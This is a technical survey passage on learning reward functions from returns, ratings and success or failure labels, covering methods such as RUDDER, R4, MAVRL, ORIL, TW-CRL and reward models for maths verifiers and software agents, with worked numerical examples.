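In attempt D, the predicted return might be 8 when the robot sets off, 9 once it has passed a difficult corner, and −3 after the grip slips. The rewards are then 8 for setting off, 1 for passing the corner, and −12 for the slip. These add up to −3, but the true return was −4, so a final correction of −1 makes the totals agree. A good move in a failed attempt can still earn a positive reward, which suits data of mixed quality.

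Because the new rewards add up to the original return, the best policy stays the same even if the network distributes the return badly, but a good distribution makes learning faster. In the ideal case, each reward equals the change in expected return under the current policy. All expected future rewards are then zero, so the learner can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

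This guarantee is of limited use to someone with a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The correction at the end requires the true return of every new trajectory, which isn't available when a policy is trained on a frozen reward model. The ideal rewards also depend on the policy. Passing the corner raises the expected return only for a robot that often spills there, whereas 10 points for delivery describes the task regardless of which robot carries the cup.

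Return prediction has its own difficulty, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If a trajectory ends with a puddle on the floor, the network can predict the low return from the puddle alone and attribute none of it to the slip that caused the puddle. They address this by giving the network the differences between successive states, so that the puddle shows up in the input only at the moment it appears.

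Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks with delayed rewards. In one, an agent has to walk up to a bomb, losing a little reward with each step, for an even chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned faster than every other method tested at every delay, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. The results were much closer on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 and raised the final score on 29, with three runs per game. The clearest gains came in four games that they selected for their delayed rewards (Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest). They warn that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, and that it can introduce spurious rewards.

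### Random subsets of steps

A segment can't be given its trajectory's return the way T-REX gives it the trajectory's rank, because the rewards from 50 steps don't generally add up to the return from all 1,000. Randomised return decomposition, introduced by Ren and colleagues, instead picks K of a trajectory's T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, multiplies the sum by T/K, and trains the reward model so that this estimate matches the return. The algorithm alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, which keeps producing new trajectories with their returns.

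The estimate is right on average but varies with the sample, and the squared error penalises that variation. Ren and colleagues show that their loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus, on average over trajectories,

T² · Var(r) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where Var(r) is the variance of the predicted rewards within a trajectory. The extra term is a regulariser that favours smooth rewards, and K sets its strength. At K = T it vanishes. At K = 1 it is so strong that, for trajectories of equal length, the best fit gives each state-action pair the average return of the trajectories that contain it, divided by T. This is essentially an older method, uniform redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) accordingly describes the randomised method as a bridge between the two, which trades some accuracy for less computation.

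In the experiments, simulated walking and running robots received their total reward only at the end of each episode. With K = 64, randomised decomposition generally beat RUDDER, uniform redistribution and two other methods over 30 runs per task. When Ren and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the variance term, the method did worse on most tasks, so the term's regularising effect seems to account for part of the gain. Raising K above 64 helped noticeably only on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

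A preference for smooth rewards could be harmful in a task with one decisive moment. In attempt A, the true reward is 0 for 19 seconds and 10 for the delivery in the last second. A random sample of five seconds produces an estimate of 40 if it includes the delivery and 0 if it doesn't, and the variance of this estimate adds 300 to the loss. The wrong reward, half a point per dry second, always produces an estimate of 10, so it adds no variance to the loss. The simulated robots earn their underlying rewards step by step, so these experiments don't test such a case.

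### Returns in a fixed dataset

*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (2022) proposes an algorithm called PARTED for learning from a fixed dataset, which neither of the previous methods has to do. PARTED first uses least squares to split each return into per-step rewards. It then computes a policy by estimating how much reward can follow from each state, subtracting a penalty wherever the data leave the rewards uncertain. The penalty makes the estimates pessimistic, so that the policy doesn't favor actions whose estimated rewards have little support in the data.

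The main result bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best one. For problems that are linear in d known features, the shortfall is at most on the order of dH³/√N, where H is the trajectory length and N is the number of trajectories. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many trajectories. Doubling the trajectory length multiplies the bound by eight, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many trajectories. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but long tasks with a single label are clearly harder.

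### What magnitudes add and what they cost

The returns determine the scale of the rewards and exactly how many seconds of spilling cancel out one delivery. The ranking left both open. If the trajectories differ in length, the returns also determine the constant reward per step.

Least-squares fitting is sensitive to wrong numbers. Suppose someone types −40 for attempt D instead of −4. With two unknowns, a for delivery and b per second of spilling, the fit moves from a = 10 and b = −1 to a = 18 and b = −3.7. Delivery now offsets about five seconds of spilling instead of ten, so leaving the cup on the counter earns more reward than delivering it with six seconds of spilling. The typo doesn't change the order of the four attempts, so it wouldn't affect a ranking loss. Squared error applies a correction proportional to the error, however large, whereas the corresponding factor in the Bradley–Terry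 loss never exceeds 1.

Squared error also depends on the scale of the returns. If returns are in the thousands in one task and below ten in another, a model trained on both will mostly fit the first. The PPO baseline for Atari avoids this problem by keeping only the sign of each reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead divide each reward by the largest one so far, so a large delayed reward still counts for more than a small immediate one.

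Human judges don't share a unit, so one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Few people could say whether a carry was worth 9 points or 8.6, so coarse ratings are easier for judges to give.

### Sorting returns into rating classes

In 2024, Devin White and colleagues introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, which treats reward learning as a classification problem. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and tests its settings.

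The reward model first predicts a return for every segment in a batch, and the method rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Next it places boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many predicted returns as the judge put there. If the judge rated five segments bad, three okay and two good, the boundaries go above the fifth and the eighth lowest predictions. The probability that a segment with rescaled return R belongs to class i, with boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, is

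Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (the same expression summed over all classes)

The product in the exponent is negative when R lies between the two boundaries and positive when R lies outside them, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. Training minimises −log Q for the class the judge chose.

The constant k represents the judge's confidence. With two classes divided at 0.5, a segment with R = 0.75 has a 56% chance of a "good" rating at k = 1 and a 92% chance at k = 10. Rose and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 10 with simulated judges and recommend a value near 1. The evidence for this is mixed. On a simulated walker with six classes, the score stayed between 912 and 931 for every k tested. On a four-legged robot with six classes, the score was 228 at k = 0.1, 478 at k = 1 and 381 at k = 10, but the margins of error were 138 or more.

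They also propose replacing the product with the squared distance between R and the midpoint of the class. For classes of equal width this changes nothing, because the two expressions differ only by a constant that cancels. When widths differ, the original formula favours the wider classes.

Rose and colleagues note that performance sometimes falls as the number of classes grows, even though more classes should provide more information. They attribute this to uneven data. The judge rates most segments early on, when the policy is still acting at random, so some classes have very few members. They address this by adjusting ordinary training settings, including the optimiser, the number of layers and the dropout rate.

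### Comparing ranks with ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* raises a different objection to this loss, which is that it pulls all the predicted returns in a class towards the middle of the class. Two carries rated "okay" may differ a good deal in quality, and if the true returns lie a little above the middle, the loss prefers some other reward function to the true one. (For the lowest and highest classes the formula actually pulls towards 0 and 1, the ends of the scale, but there too it favours a single value for every member.)

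The alternative, called R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each step it draws one trajectory from every rating class, predicts their returns, ranks the predictions from 0 upwards, and takes the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. Suppose three trajectories have ratings 1, 2 and 0 (neutral, good and bad), and the model's predictions give them ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

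The good trajectory is ranked correctly, so it adds nothing to the loss. The model ranks the bad trajectory above the neutral one, so training raises the predicted return of the neutral one and lowers that of the bad one. Once the order is right, the loss is zero, however far apart the predicted returns are.

Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the rewards usually doesn't change them. The gradient is then zero, and gradient descent can't improve the rewards. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly. In the paper's example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

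The paper proves that if the ratings are noise-free and the model can represent the true reward, the reward functions that minimize the loss are exactly those that rank every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. The proof still holds when the soft ranks have some error, up to about 0.45 with three classes. The ranks in the illustration above are too soft for the proof to apply, but with less smoothing, soft ranks usually equal the ordinary ones.

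The theorem doesn't help to choose among those reward functions. Attempts A and B both have five stars, so R4 doesn't constrain their order. In effect, R4 converts ratings into a ranking with ties, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all pairs with different ratings would be trained toward the same orderings. The experiments on fixed datasets compare R4 only with rating-based learning and the true reward, so they can't show whether R4's squared error on ranks works better than the simpler Bradley–Terry fit.

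R4 performs well compared with rating-based learning. The table shows the average true return of policies trained on each learned reward (higher is better, even when negative).

| Task | Source of ratings | R4 | Rating-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | simulated | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | simulated | 9,212 | 8,486 |
| HalfCheetah | simulated | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| Reacher | people | −27.7 | −44.6 |
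| Hopper | people | 1,410 | 724 |

With simulated ratings and five runs per method, the evidence for a difference in final return is weak on the pendulum (p = 0.31) and HalfCheetah (p = 0.07), although R4 learned significantly faster on both. The main text reports p-values below 0.03 for every task, but the detailed results include no p-value below 0.04 for Reacher.

The results with ratings from people are more persuasive. Eight participants watched clips of the robots, and training used 100 ratings per participant for each task. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put a single clip in a class, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns on both tasks.

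One reason may be that errors in the ratings partly cancel. With noisy ratings, the squared error is smallest when a trajectory's rank matches its average rating, so the order is right as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. In a test on the pendulum, the experimenters moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as rating-based learning with 10% changed.

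A second set of experiments used six simulated tasks and collected ratings while the policy was training. R4 reached a significantly higher final return than all four rival methods on four of the six tasks. On the task of making a humanoid stand, it scored 537, while no rival scored above 31. The comparison somewhat favours R4 over the three rivals that learn from pairwise preferences, because R4's simulated judge began with as many as 17 rating classes based directly on the true return. A single rating could therefore provide far more information than a choice between two segments. However, each preference requires someone to watch two segments instead of one.

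R4's higher policy returns don't always come from a more accurate reward. On a cheetah-running task, its learned reward ranked trajectories less accurately than that of PEBBLE, a preference-based method (0.60 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). R4's policy still earned a return of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's.

### Combining label types

A robot's owner may have a few demonstrations, some ratings and a log of the times someone hit the emergency stop. A simple way to use them all is to train a reward model on each and average the outputs, but the models may have quite different scales. MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, instead looks for one reward function that makes all the labels probable together:

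p(reward | all labels) ∝ p(reward) × p(comparisons | reward) × p(ratings | reward) × …

Each label type needs only a formula for the label's probability given the reward. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. For ratings, Baur and colleagues add logistic noise to the return and use cutpoints to divide the result into ratings. With cutpoints at 0 and 4, a trajectory with a return of 5 has a 73% chance of the top rating, 26% of the middle one and under 1% of the lowest. The formula for demonstrations makes better actions exponentially more likely. For emergency stops, the chance of intervention at each moment grows with the mistakes so far, and older mistakes count for less.

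The reward network outputs a mean and a variance for each state and action, and the variance shows where the labels leave the reward uncertain. A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, which is needed in the formulas for demonstrations and stops. An extra term in the loss keeps the two networks consistent. The user doesn't have to set weights for the different label types, but must either specify how noisy each type is or let the method estimate it.

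On a small grid world, the label types had different strengths. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but not elsewhere. Comparisons provided information about more of the grid, but sometimes led to high reward for places only because trajectories often passed through them. Ratings identified the goal and little else, and stops identified the dangerous areas.

Baur and colleagues then trained policies in six environments and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. On a grid with a cliff, all four types together scored 100, the best single type scored 84, and averaging separately trained models scored 55. On a lunar lander, however, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four types together scored 94.

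Part of the gain came from having more labels. On the grids, the full combination used 385 labels, while single types used between 1 and 256. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total at 64, the combination's score on a grid with sparse rewards dropped from 100 to 53, below the 70 that comparisons alone achieved. On the three control tasks, with the total fixed at 64 or 256, combinations mostly did about as well as the best single type. Splitting a small number of labels among four types may leave too few of each to be useful.

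The simulated judges followed the same formulas that the model assumes, so Baur and colleagues also corrupted the labels to test how much the method depends on this. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the full combination kept at least 90% of its performance on two of the grids, while a model trained on corrupted comparisons alone kept 25% on one of them. Corrupting demonstrations, however, cut the combination to between 38% and 50% of its normal performance, about as much as corrupting all four types at once. Each grid had only one demonstration, and the model treated it as nearly perfect behaviour even though it was close to random.

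## How is a reward function fitted to successes and failures?

A success label doesn't include a numerical score for the learner to regress on, and it doesn't rank one success above another. One option is to rank every success above every failure and reuse the Bradley–Terry loss. The methods below instead compare what happens in the two groups and differ mainly in which parts of an attempt they credit or blame for the outcome.

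### Matching the successes and avoiding the failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended a method that learns only from successes. The original method writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, as in the regression on scores, and counts how often each feature occurs in an average success. It then looks for the most random policy that produces the same average counts, which avoids commitments that the data don't support. The search plans a policy for the current weights, compares its counts with those of the successes, and adjusts each weight:

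w ← w − α · (policy's count − successes' count)

Here α is a small step size. If the policy spills for five seconds per trip and the successful trajectories spill for three, the weight on spilling falls, so the next policy spills less.

In the extended method, the failures contribute a second weight v for each feature, and the reward uses w + v:

v = (policy's count − failures' count) / λ

If the policy spills for three seconds and the failures spill for four, v is −1/λ, which pushes the policy further from the failures. A smaller λ gives the failures more influence. Because v changes immediately while w changes gradually, the policy can oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, so that the failures have almost no effect at first, and reduce it at every iteration until it reaches a minimum.

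A failed attempt may have gone wrong in only one respect. If successes and failures have similar counts for a feature, v shrinks for that feature as the policy approaches the successes, so the failures have little effect on it. They still strongly affect the features where the two groups differ.

The method treats all successes alike, even when some are better than others. In the cup example, attempts A, B and C all count as successes, and they spill for three seconds on average. A policy that matches them should also spill for three seconds on average, because the labels don't distinguish A from C. The failures can't correct this, because the policy must match the successes and can only avoid the failures as far as that allows.

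The requirement also limits what failures can add. Only the sum w + v affects the policy, and matching the successes determines that sum, except for changes that don't alter the policy. If both groups start from the same states, the method should therefore converge to the same policy with or without the failures. Failures can still help if the starting states differ or if the search stops before it converges.

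Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a robot has to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. They varied the relation between the two groups:

| Scenario | What the successes show | What the failures show |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle, but also reaching the target |
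| Complementary | Reaching the target only | Hitting the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, adding failures gave policies that scored higher on the reward behind the successes, averaged over 20 runs. In the complementary scenario, the policies also avoided the obstacle better than the successes did. In plots from the contrasting scenario, the reward learned from successes alone is flat around the obstacle, and adding failures produces a dip there, which may explain the improvement. The advantage persisted when the number of starting states rose from 5 to 2,000 for successes and stayed at 5 for failures. However, the comparisons stop after 60 iterations, so part of the advantage may be faster learning.

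The test on robot data is less direct. An expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person 47 times while avoiding another person. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted one reward to each group, treated these as the true rewards, and generated new demonstrations from them. Adding failures again led to better policies, but the rewards had the form that the method assumes, and the policies were not run on a real robot. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang later turned failed grasps into constraints on the reward and used function approximators for both the reward and the policy.

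### Using a classifier's score as the reward

A classifier needs no planning step while the reward is being fitted. It learns to tell states in successes from other states, and its output, a number between 0 and 1, becomes the reward. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, use this approach for a common situation in robotics, where the owner has a few known successes and a large store of recordings that nobody has labelled. Their method, ORIL, treats the unlabelled recordings as negatives and minimises

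L = mean over demonstrations of [−log R(s)] + mean over unlabelled data of [−log(1 − R(s))]

where R(s) is the classifier's output for state s. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on all the recordings, with R(s) as the reward for each state.

Some of the unlabelled attempts are successes, so some of the classifier's negative examples are mislabelled. With unlimited data, this would do little harm. It would compress the range of scores, but states more typical of success would still score higher. For example, if a quarter of the unlabelled attempts are successes and look just like the demonstrations, a state that occurs only in successes gets a score of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 instead of 1.

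When data is limited, a large network can memorise the demonstrations, giving each of their states a reward of 1 and every other state a 0, including those in unlabelled successes. This minimises the loss, but the rewards do not show which unlabelled behaviour the policy should copy.

ORIL's main remedy is positive-unlabelled learning. The unlabelled data mix successes, with share η, and failures, with share 1 − η. The average loss on failures can therefore be worked out by subtracting the successes' contribution from the average over the unlabelled data. The corrected loss is

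L = η · mean over demonstrations of [−log R(s)] + mean over unlabelled data of [−log(1 − R(s))] − η · mean over demonstrations of [−log(1 − R(s))]

If η is right, the ideal output is the probability that a state drawn from the unlabelled data belongs to a success. Żołna and colleagues set η = 0.5 everywhere. They say about a quarter of their robot-arm episodes were successful, but the number of demonstrations they drew implies a share between a third and 60%, depending on the task.

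The arm experiments used 8,000 episodes per task, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The table gives average returns for two of the four tasks.

| Method | Sliding a block | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier, general regularisation only | 173 | 232 |
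| Classifier, positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier, early states constrained | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows what a classifier that had fully memorised its training data would achieve. General regularisation alters the images at random and fits the reward on only half of the unlabelled data. The constraint on early states discourages the classifier from telling the two sets apart by the first ten observations of an episode, before any meaningful behaviour has happened. The variant with this constraint was the best on one task but worse than general regularisation alone on the other.

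Żołna and colleagues also doubled the size of four datasets of simulated bodies by adding episodes from poor policies. The return of ORIL's policy rose from 406 to 446 on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The return from imitating all the data fell on every task, by as much as 37%. The extra failures seem to do less damage when a learned reward can filter them.

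In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) instead train the classifier on failures and reward behaviour that differs from them. They report results competitive with existing methods. Differing from known failures is weak evidence of success, though, because the data may omit many ways of failing.

### Weighting states by time

A robot that drops a cup at the table may carry it the same way for most of the trip as a robot that delivers it. A classifier then receives opposite labels for the states they share and has to average them. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this conflict by giving early states less weight.

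Li and colleagues start with trap states. In the strict definition, a trap state is never a goal, and every action from it leads to another trap state. For example, when an object has fallen off the table, the arm can no longer reach it. The environment does not penalize entering a trap, so a learner can keep repeating the same mistake. Li and colleagues then loosen the definition to include states that only a strong policy can escape. They treat the last state of a failed attempt as a likely trap and assume that earlier states are less likely to be traps.

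The weight of the state at step t, in an attempt of T steps, is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ, with f = (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1)

Here f is the chance of falling into a trap at step t, which grows exponentially, and (1 − f)ᵗ is the chance of having escaped t times in a row. This formula makes the weight somewhat too high because it applies the current step's chance to all the earlier steps. With T = 20 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.003 at step 5, 0.06 at step 10, 0.72 at step 15 and almost 1 at step 18.

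Each state in a success gets the label +w(t), and each state in a failure gets −w(t). The reward network minimises the squared difference between its outputs and these labels, so the reward for a state that occurs in several attempts is close to the average of its labels. Early states get almost no reward or punishment, and the policy can still find another route to the goal.

This works less well when a successful attempt has a flaw near its end. In attempt C, which lasted 20 seconds, the robot was still spilling water at second 15, yet the label there would be +0.72. Conversely, if a robot ran out of time close to the table, its promising position would get a label near −1.

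The full procedure alternates between fitting the reward, training a policy and collecting new attempts. It can begin with successes alone, because the policy soon supplies failures of its own. For tasks without a clear goal, a threshold on the return divides the attempts into successes and failures. Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight benchmarks, with five runs each:

| Benchmark | TW-CRL | Best rival |
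|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273.1 | 208.2 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253.1 | 196.3 |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201.3 | 113.9 |
| MountainCar | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| HumanStand | 144.7 | 135.4 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| PandaReach | −5.98 | −5.97 |
| PandaPush | −34.9 | −76.1 |

The method's lead over the best competing method is clearest on the second trap maze and in pushing an object across a table, where a mistake can be irreversible. But the lead is slightly smaller on the first trap maze than on U-Maze, which has no traps, so traps can't explain all of it. In the first trap maze, the policy did find a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations had used. Most of the competing methods learn only from successes, so these results don't show how much of the lead comes from the time weights and how much from using failures at all.

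Li and colleagues tested time weighting and the use of both successes and failures separately on the two trap mazes. With constant labels of +1 and −1, the agent learned more slowly and reached lower final returns than with time-weighted labels, especially on the harder maze. Using only successes or only failures also slowed learning and slightly lowered the final return, but either one worked better than training without demonstrations. The evidence for time weighting comes mainly from these two mazes, which were built to contain traps.

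### Verifiers for language models

It is easy to collect labelled attempts from a language model if a program can check the final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used such attempts to train a verifier, a second language model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They first trained a generator on about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They trained the generator for only two passes through the data because its solutions became less varied after that. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the verifier picked one.

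With this selection, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Verification gave no benefit on small training sets. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the verifier memorises the right answers before it learns anything general about correct reasoning.

The labels contain errors, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Each label also applies to a whole solution, and Cobbe and colleagues compared two verifiers that used these labels differently. One gave a single score after the last token. The other gave a score after every token and was trained to predict the final outcome each time. The second verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, while the first soon overfitted, though dropout reduced this. The per-token scores are running predictions of the outcome, like those in RUDDER, and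 differ from rewards for individual tokens.

Results improved as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400 and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the argument.

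### Reward models for software agents

Software agents make longer attempts, in which they receive a bug report, read and edit files, run commands, and submit a change. *SWE-Master* (2026) labels an attempt 1 if the change passes every unit test, both those that failed before and those that should keep passing, and 0 otherwise.

An agent can receive a 0 for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its work. Some agents kept writing and revising tests without submitting a change, so they received 0 despite partial progress, and training eventually collapsed. In other runs, the isolated computing environment failed to start. *SWE-Master* excludes these runs from training because labeling them as failures would penalize the agent for a fault in the environment.

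*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on passing and failing runs so that it could judge new runs without executing tests. The model reads the whole run and answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers. The paper evaluated the model on 32 runs for each of 500 tasks, using three measures. AUC is the chance that a random passing run scores above a random failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of passes. The third measure is the share of tasks solved when the model picks one of the 32 runs for each task.

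They then varied the ratio of passing to failing runs, keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Flash and Max are the two agent models whose runs the reward model evaluated.

| Pass : fail | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
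| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues recommend a 2:1 ratio of passing to failing runs, the highest they could test with the passing runs they had. The ratio had little effect on the ordering of runs. AUC varied by less than 0.03 and the share of solved tasks by at most 2.4 percentage points, but calibration error varied more than fourfold.

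A second experiment varied which models produced the training runs. "Same model" means the agent being judged also produced the training runs, and "other model" means Claude Sonnet 4 produced them.

| Training runs from | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
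| Other model | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

Mixing the sources improved AUC for both agents. It greatly improved calibration for Flash but not for Max, and it slightly reduced the number of tasks Max solved. A difference of one percentage point is only five tasks, so the AUC results are more convincing. They fit the idea that a mixture makes it harder for the reward model to rely on one agent's habits.

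The amount of data mattered more than either choice. A reward model trained on 500 runs had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 training runs, giving the reward model more candidates could lower the share of solved tasks.

The model worked best as a training reward when combined with unit tests. Agents trained on both solved 54.8% of the test tasks, compared with 51.8% for unit tests alone. Another reward model picked the best run about as well, but had lower AUC and worse calibration, and it was harmful as a training reward. Its agent scored 15.0 on a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 30.0 for unit tests alone. Because its AUC was also lower, the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from worse calibration.

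### Correcting for class imbalance

Class imbalance means one outcome is much more common than the other. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a classifier that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but useless as a reward. A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of successes and failures, or to give the rarer outcome more weight. ORIL's uncorrected loss has the same effect because it averages over each set separately. After balancing, however, the classifier's output no longer estimates the probability of success at the original success rate.

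Suppose a classifier trained on balanced classes gives an attempt a score of 0.80. The odds are 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1, so attempts with this score are four times as common among successes as among failures. Now take 1,000 new attempts, of which 50 succeed and 950 fail. If 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures get this score, that is 20 successes and 95 failures. The actual chance of success for an attempt with this score is 20/115, or about 0.17.

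The general correction multiplies the odds:

corrected odds = output odds × (success odds in use / success odds in training)

Here that gives odds of 4 × (1/19) / 1 = 4/19, again a probability of 0.17. The correction assumes that successes and failures each look the same in training and in use, and that only their proportions differ.

The gap between the raw score and the actual chance of success matters when someone reads the score as a probability or compares it with a threshold. A raw score of 0.95 here corresponds to an actual chance of one half, so an owner who accepts every attempt with a raw score above 0.5 would accept many failures. The gap also matters when comparing tasks. On a task where 60% of attempts succeed, a raw score of 0.80 means a chance of 0.86, so equal scores on different tasks don't mean equal chances of success.

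Within one task, the correction never changes the order of two attempts that each have a single score, so the verifier would pick the same solution out of 100 with or without it. The order can change if the scores are used as rewards for individual states and added up. Suppose one trajectory has two states with scores of 0.80 and 0.80, and another has two with scores of 0.99 and 0.50. The raw sums are 1.60 and 1.49, so the first trajectory ranks higher. After correction for a 5% success rate, the sums are 0.35 and 0.89, and the second ranks higher. Using the logarithm of the odds as the reward avoids this for trajectories of equal length, because the correction then adds the same constant to each state's reward.

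The correction also explains much of the calibration result in Shum and colleagues' first experiment. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training runs passed, but Max passes 67% of the time, so the reward model scores its runs much too low. The formula would raise a raw score of 0.20 to about 0.80. At 2:1, 67% of the training runs passed, matching Max's pass rate, and the error is much lower. The correction doesn't explain why the error is lower at 1:4 than at 1:2, or why 2:1 does better than 1:1 on Flash, which passes about half the time.

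A correction for a fixed success rate becomes outdated as a policy trains on the reward. If the policy's success rate rises from 5% to 60%, a correction for 5% makes the scores far too low. The owner then has to estimate the new rate, for example by labelling a random sample of recent attempts.

### Too few successes to learn from

Reweighting can't supply successes that the data don't contain. Karch, Colas and colleagues faced this problem in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (2020), where an agent in a simulated two-dimensional world follows instructions such as "grasp red cat" or "grow green animal". Growing an animal requires bringing it food or water. The reward function is a classifier that takes a state and an instruction and predicts whether the agent has carried out the instruction.

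They first collected 50,000 trajectories from a policy that acted at random. For some instructions, very few of these trajectories were positive examples, and the reward function performed poorly. They then replaced the data with 50,000 trajectories from a trained agent, which contained more successes, and used these for their experiments on the reward function. Both datasets were the same size, so the problem was what the first one contained. However, someone with only random data could not use this solution, because the agent had learned alongside its own reward function, using descriptions from a simulated partner.

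Another option is to make the task easier until some attempts succeed. In an example from *RLAnything* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, an agent failed every attempt at a computer task. A second model summarised the agent's errors and added tips to the instructions, and the success rate rose from zero to one in eight. The learner can then compare successes with failures, although the successes come from an easier version of the task.

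## Why can a reward that predicts the labels well still train a bad policy?

A reward model can reproduce all its training labels, predict the labels of new trajectories correctly, and still lead to a useless policy. The simplest cause is that several reward functions may fit the same labels exactly, even without noise or neural networks, and policies trained on them may behave in opposite ways.

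### The door and the coin

Suppose a dataset contains three trajectories of a robot moving through a building. Each trajectory has four steps, and each step takes the robot to a door, a coin, or somewhere else.

| Trajectory | Door | Coin | Elsewhere | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both twice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Let d, c and e be the rewards for one step at the door, at the coin and elsewhere. The trajectory that visits neither gives 4e = 0, so e = 0. Visiting both once gives d + c = 2, and visiting both twice gives 2d + 2c = 4, which is the same equation. The labels therefore fix only the sum of d and c. Setting d = 0 and c = 2 fits them perfectly, but so does d = 2 and c = 0, or d = 5 and c = −3.

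Suppose only the coin has true value, but the fitted reward is all on the door. The trained policy then stays at the door for four steps, which gives a predicted return of 8 and a true return of 0. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake if the held-out trajectories also visit the door and the coin equally often, because the true and fitted rewards then predict the same returns.

A fourth trajectory visits the door once, never visits the coin, spends three steps elsewhere and has a return of 0. This gives d + 3e = 0, so d must be 0 and c must be 2.

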